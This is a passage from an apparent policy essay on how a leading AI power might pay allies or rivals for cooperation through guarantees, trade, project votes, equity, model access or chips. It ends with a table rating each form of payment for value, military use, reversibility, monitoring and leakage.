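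France gave its former African colonies a less explicit guarantee from the early 1960s. It declined to put down a coup in Côte d'Ivoire in December 1999, and the country later fell into a long civil war. Two cases, both about internal conflict, can't show how well guarantees work, but they do show that a guarantor can change its mind. That flexibility is useful to the leading state but worrying for an ally with no programme of its own to fall back on.

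Part of the saving comes from using the same troops to protect several countries, which assumes that they will not all need help at once. That assumption is weaker for the United States in East Asia, where a war over Taiwan could endanger both Japan and South Korea. A guarantee can also draw the leader into a war it would have avoided. But it may reduce the recipient's military spending if, as Langlotz and Potrafke suppose, protected states keep smaller armies.

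Trade concessions are easier to limit. If the leader removes a 10% tariff on $20 billion of an ally's exports, the ally's firms and their customers save up to $2 billion a year, and the leader can restore the tariff if the ally leaves the agreement. Trade also frees resources for the armed forces, as Gowa argued, but the effect is spread across the whole economy. The difficulty is mostly political, since the leader's own producers would lose sales because of a deal about AI.

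The leader can also give the ally a vote in the joint project. A vote contains no technology, but it can transfer power by another route, depending on the voting rule and on what the members decide. Suppose the United States has 60 votes, Japan 25 and Canada 15:

| Votes needed to pass a decision | Who has to agree | What the allies' votes are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 51 | The United States alone | Nothing |
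| 67 | The United States and either ally | The allies can block a decision only together |
| 80 | The United States and Japan | Japan has a veto, and Canada's votes are worth nothing |
| 90 | All three | Each ally has a veto |

Depending on the voting rules, Canada's 15 votes can carry no power or as much as America's 60. A veto over the choice of a research site gives an ally little power, but a veto over training the next model lets it delay a system that the United States may want for defence and ask for chips or model weights in return for its consent. Members may also need secret briefings to vote sensibly, and those briefings can reveal know-how.

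Votes in the project have an advantage for the leader, because a state that leaves loses them. A vote on suspending access could give the ally some of the protection that Washington has refused to promise, but the United States would still control any machines on its own soil and could ignore the result.

### Can a leader share benefits without sharing power?

A leader *shares benefits* when its payment makes another state better off without much changing the balance of power between them. It *shares power* when the payment does change that balance, as model weights, offensive weapons or a veto over important decisions might. The two categories overlap, because enough money also makes a state more powerful if the leader can't take it back. The category also depends on the recipient, so 20,000 chips might be a benefit to Iceland but a source of power to a state that was about to train a frontier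 model.

Sharing benefits alone may not be enough to win a large concession. If the United States asked China to stop developing its most advanced AI, Chinese leaders would have the same doubts about American promises that Gorbachev had at Reykjavik. They would probably want something that left China able to resist, and providing it would mean sharing power. Paying states to close AI programmes also rewards those that have one, so other governments may expand theirs in the hope of being paid to close them.

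*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, proposes a framework with three parts: redistributing economic gains, transferring technology and building local skills, and preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities. Its aim is fairness towards the countries where most of the world's people live, rather than buying cooperation. A leading state worried about its power could easily combine redistribution with preventing the spread of dangerous capabilities, by sending money abroad and keeping its most dangerous models at home. Technology transfer would be harder because know-how is difficult to limit.

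Without that transfer, though, a country paid in money and finished applications may never learn to build AI. Dennis and colleagues also warn of coercion, which is a serious risk with services and yearly payments because the leader can stop them. A lump sum carries less of that risk, and the recipient could invest it in universities and electricity supply.

Equity might offer a compromise. A neutral trustee could hold the ally's shares and pay it the dividends unless an independent panel found that the ally had broken the agreement. The leader could not then cut off the income by itself, and the ally would still have no frontier AI programme. But a state with a large AI income and no AI of its own could depend on others for its defence, as Kuwait did in 1991, when, despite its oil wealth, it needed a foreign coalition to expel the Iraqi army.

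### Comparing the forms of payment

The scores below are judgements that assume the recipient is a friendly, mid-sized power with some AI programme of its own. Many of the scores for military use would be higher for a close rival. "Reversibility" means how far the leader can end the payment's effect, and "monitoring" means how easily the leader can see what the recipient does with the payment. "Leakage" is the risk that the payment, or the money it frees, goes somewhere the leader did not intend.

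| Payment | Value to recipient | Military use | Reversibility | Ease of monitoring | Risk of leakage | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lump sum | High | Low | Low | Low | Medium | It can pay for anything, and the leader can't get it back. |
| Yearly share of revenue | High | Low | High | Low | Medium | The recipient has to stay in the agreement to keep receiving it. |
| Non-voting equity | High | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | The project can buy the shares back unless the recipient has sold them. |
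| Finished applications | Low | Low | Medium | Medium | Low | Each does one job; the leader can stop a service but not recall a released model. |
| Software repairs | Medium | Low | Low | High | Medium | They protect the recipient but can reveal the flaw to others. |
| Lists of unfixed flaws | Medium | High | Low | Low | High | Attackers can use them until somebody makes and installs the repairs. |
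| Security guarantee | High | Medium | High | High | Low | It protects the recipient without technology, for as long as the leader keeps its word. |
| Votes in the project | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | They end with membership, but a veto can win other payments. |
| Trade concessions | Medium | Low | High | Low | Medium | The gains spread through the economy, and the leader can restore the tariff. |
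| Supervised model access | High | Medium | High | High | Medium | The owner can close the account, but users can train other models on the answers. |
| Model the owner runs in the recipient's country | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | The data stays at home, but the host could seize the machines. |
| Licensed weights | High | High | Low | Low | High | The recipient can copy the model and remove its safeguards. |
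| Openly released weights | Medium | High | Low | Low | High | Everyone gets them, so they don't reward a state for signing. |
| Compute rented in the leader's country | High | Medium | High | Medium | Medium | The operator can stop the service, but the recipient keeps any model it has trained. |
| Data centre abroad run by the leader's firm | High | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium | The operator can switch it off remotely, but seized chips keep working. |
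| New chips sold outright | High | High | Low | Low | High | Only the new owner controls how it uses them and who gets them next. |
| Older or weaker chips | Medium | Medium | Low | Low | Medium | The leader has no more control, but each lost chip matters less. |
| Chips with built-in limits | High | Medium | Medium | High | Low | These scores assume secure devices that developers had only designed by 2025. |
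| A finished training method | High | Medium | Low | Low | High | It spreads easily but loses value as methods improve. |
| Joint training of frontier models | High | High | Low | Low | High | The recipient's engineers keep the skills and can build what the leader withheld. |
| Safety procedures and verification research | Low | Low | Low | Medium | Low | The leader benefits too, so the recipient may not count them as compensation. |
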